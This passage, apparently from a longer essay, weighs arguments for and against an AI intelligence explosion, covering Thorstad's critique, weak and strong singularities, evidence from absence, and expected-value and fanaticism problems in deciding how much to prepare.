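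Readers of their forum post questioned the model's assumption that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of researchers. One worried, like Henrich, that identical copies bring fewer new ideas than varied colleagues do. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a brilliant researcher. Her copies could retrain in other areas, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to settle for less talented people. Both points are reasonable. The disagreement matters most for a company running millions of copies, and nobody has tried that with researchers as good as Ava.

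Thorstad dislikes the distinction between weak and strong singularities. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast recorded in October 2025, he accuses people of using the word "weak" to back out of what defenders originally said, and of citing nobody for the definition. A defence of the weak version does not answer his paper, but the distinction is older than he suggests. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) had already defined a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds ours, and a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. Vinge's 1993 Singularity required greater-than-human intelligence but no particular growth curve.

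A weaker version of the Singularity idea must be at least as probable as the strong version, because any future that fits the strong version also fits the weaker one. Someone can consistently give a probability of 1 per cent to infinite growth and 20 per cent to a rapid but limited acceleration. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but describes it as credible that self-improvement could bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

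The weaker claims also differ from one another. Harris suspects that some people mean AI that can do most useful work, while others mean AI that can overpower everyone. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a middle position, in which the economy grows more than tenfold in a decade. That is about 26 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, but people could still stay in control.

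### The opposite default

Chalmers holds that his conclusion follows unless a defeater, such as a war or a ban, intervenes. Diminishing returns are not a defeater in his sense, because they would make one of his premises, proportionality, false. He has to support his premises himself, so even on his own terms, a sceptic who says that proportionality lacks evidence doesn't have to produce a defeater.

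In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defend a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and a "good chance" that an intelligence explosion would then produce vastly superhuman AI. Their evidence is necessarily indirect. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, an abstract for an earlier version of the chapter, start from precedents for radical speed-ups. Such evidence can support treating the outcome as a serious possibility, but how likely it is remains unclear. The chance of both steps is 20 per cent if "substantial" means 50 per cent and "good" means 40, but only 2 per cent if they mean 10 and 20.

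The psychologist Steven Pinker states the sceptical default in its simplest form. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes him saying that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it is likely, and listing domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars that never arrived. The page replies that science fiction comes true several times a year. Neither set of examples helps much, because anyone can add to it. Pinker is right that picturing a future is not evidence for it, but Good offered an argument, and a reply has to address its premises.

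A court needs a burden of proof because it has to convict or acquit, but a person deciding what to believe can settle on a probability and change it as evidence arrives. So a demand for stronger evidence is useful only if the person making it says what would count. One commenter on Harris asked Thorstad's side what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would be convincing. Estimates of r from research that AI mostly does by itself would be good evidence, since they would test the growth assumptions directly.

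### No counterargument yet

Some people believe in the Singularity partly because they have never heard a decisive objection to it. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Scott Aaronson argued that this "argument from absence of counterarguments" gets weaker the further into the future a forecast reaches, because there is more time to discover an unexpected reason why the goal was mistaken. He applied the same doubt to quantum computers, his own subject.

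Suppose, with an invented figure, that each decade brings a 10 per cent chance of discovering such a problem. A forecast for ten years ahead has a 90 per cent chance of escaping one. For a forecast a century ahead, the chance is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

Today's lack of objections therefore supports the distant forecast much less. But an unexpected discovery could also make AI easier to build, so a long wait adds uncertainty in both directions.

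Aaronson also guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight had looked fifty years away or impossible even when it was five years away. Progress since 2008 has made Aaronson's guess look much too long, but it doesn't affect his point about distant forecasts.

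### When absence of evidence counts

Missing evidence counts against a claim only if the evidence would probably have appeared by now if the claim were true. The absence of smoke in a kitchen is good evidence that nothing is burning there, but it is almost no evidence against a gas leak.

If a sudden intelligence explosion were going to start in one laboratory in 2040 and run its course within weeks, the records of AI research in 2026 might look just as they would if no explosion were ever coming. In that case, the likelihood ratio of finding no sign in 2026 is close to 1, and someone who gave this scenario a 10 per cent chance should stay at about 10 per cent.

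Now suppose a second person gives a 10 per cent chance to the claim that a gradual process has been running for six years, with each doubling of software efficiency taking less time than the last. Such a process ought to show up in the data. If the chance of seeing no clear sign is 30 per cent when the process is real and 90 per cent when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is one-third, and seeing no clear sign should lower her belief to about 3.6 per cent. These percentages are invented too, but she has a reason to change her mind, whereas the first person has almost none.

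Secrecy makes a lack of public evidence less informative. If a company removes the most revealing figures from its reports, the public may see nothing even when something is happening, so the likelihood ratio moves back towards 1.

The same test applies to Thorstad's complaint that the arguments for the singularity hypothesis are weak. A shortage of strong evidence counts against the hypothesis only if researchers should have found some by then. When he wrote his working paper in 2022, AI did hardly any AI research, so nobody could have measured how well it improved itself, and the shortage was to be expected whether or not the hypothesis was true. If the shortage persisted through several years of automated research, it would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

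### Stakes do not change the odds

How likely an event is and how much to do about it are separate questions. A family may insure its house against fire even if it thinks a fire is very unlikely. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a "serious chance" of an intelligence explosion is reason to act now, because the explosion could bring new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies and decisions that would be hard to reverse.

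Suppose that a programme of preparation costs $1 billion. If an explosion happens, it would cause $1 trillion of damage, and the programme would prevent a tenth of that. With a 5 per cent chance of an explosion, the expected benefit is

$$0.05 \times 0.1 \times \$1{,}000 \text{ billion} = \$5 \text{ billion}$$

The programme is worth its cost even though the explosion probably won't happen. If the damage were $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the expected benefit would double to $10 billion, but the chance of an explosion would still be 5 per cent. If the damage stayed at $1 trillion and the chance were only 0.5 per cent, the expected benefit would fall to $0.5 billion, less than the programme's cost.

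A good result in this calculation isn't enough to justify the programme, because the money has other uses. Thorstad points out on Into AI Safety that charities can save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 people, if charities could spend that much equally well. The programme has to do more good than that.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes gives strange results when the stakes are enormous. If 10<sup>40</sup> people might live in the future, an action with a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of making that future happen has an expected value of 10<sup>20</sup> lives, far more than saving everyone alive today. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that a large enough prize outweighs any ordinary good, however improbable the prize is. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger exploits this reasoning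 by promising an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet.

One reply is to limit how much value any outcome can have. The difficulty, Thorstad explains, is that if a world of 10 billion happy people is half as good as a world can be, adding 10<sup>297</sup> more can be worth no more than those first 10 billion. Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities, but Thorstad says it is hard to state such a rule without creating new problems. For example, suppose everyone ignores risks below one in a million. A thousand factories, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a disaster, could all skip their safety checks, although together they create a risk of about 1 in 2,000.

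Jacob Haimes, the podcast's host, asks why anyone would believe that the person offering such a reward could pay it. If our doubt grows tenfold whenever the promised reward does, a bigger promise doesn't raise the expected value. This reasoning works well when a stranger in the street makes the promise, but it is less clear why our doubt should grow in exact proportion to the size of humanity's possible future.

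Thorstad is undecided about fanaticism and concedes that it is very hard to find a decision theory that avoids it. He objects more directly to the vast numbers, which hold only if the danger of extinction soon falls to almost nothing and stays there. If the risk were 20 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries, and getting through this one would not secure 10<sup>40</sup> lives. People often explain the fall in risk by saying that superintelligent AI will protect us, but that assumes the hypothesis in dispute.

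None of these puzzles arises for a person who gives an explosion a 5 per cent chance and counts only the people now alive. She can weigh preparation against other good causes as usual, and has to decide when to start. Thorstad notes that if the danger is distant, later generations will know more and be richer, and today's safety work may not fit their machines. Forethought addresses a different kind of delay, arguing that we can't leave all of these problems to future AI systems. Some early steps, such as requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, take little effort and would be informative even if no explosion ever came.
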